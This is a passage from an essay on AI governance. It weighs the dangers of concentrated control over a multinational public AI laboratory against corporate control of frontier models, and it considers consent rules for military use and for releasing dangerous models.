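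The UAE moves quickly partly because few people make the decisions, but that concentration of power would be dangerous if a public laboratory built very powerful models. Whoever controlled the laboratory could use the models for surveillance or military advantage, with little to stop them. MAGIC's ban on outside development would increase the danger, because no independent developer could offer an alternative or check the consortium's claims.

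Supporters can reply that a handful of companies already control the strongest models, and voters cannot remove their managers. A laboratory with many member states would be harder for any one government to misuse. But if every important decision needed those states' consent, the laboratory would struggle to keep up with companies that need only their board's approval. Its founders could let the director hire staff and run experiments freely while requiring the members' consent for military use or the release of a dangerous model. The laboratory could then move quickly where speed matters most. But the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic show that governments may use their control over a model to remove limits on its use.
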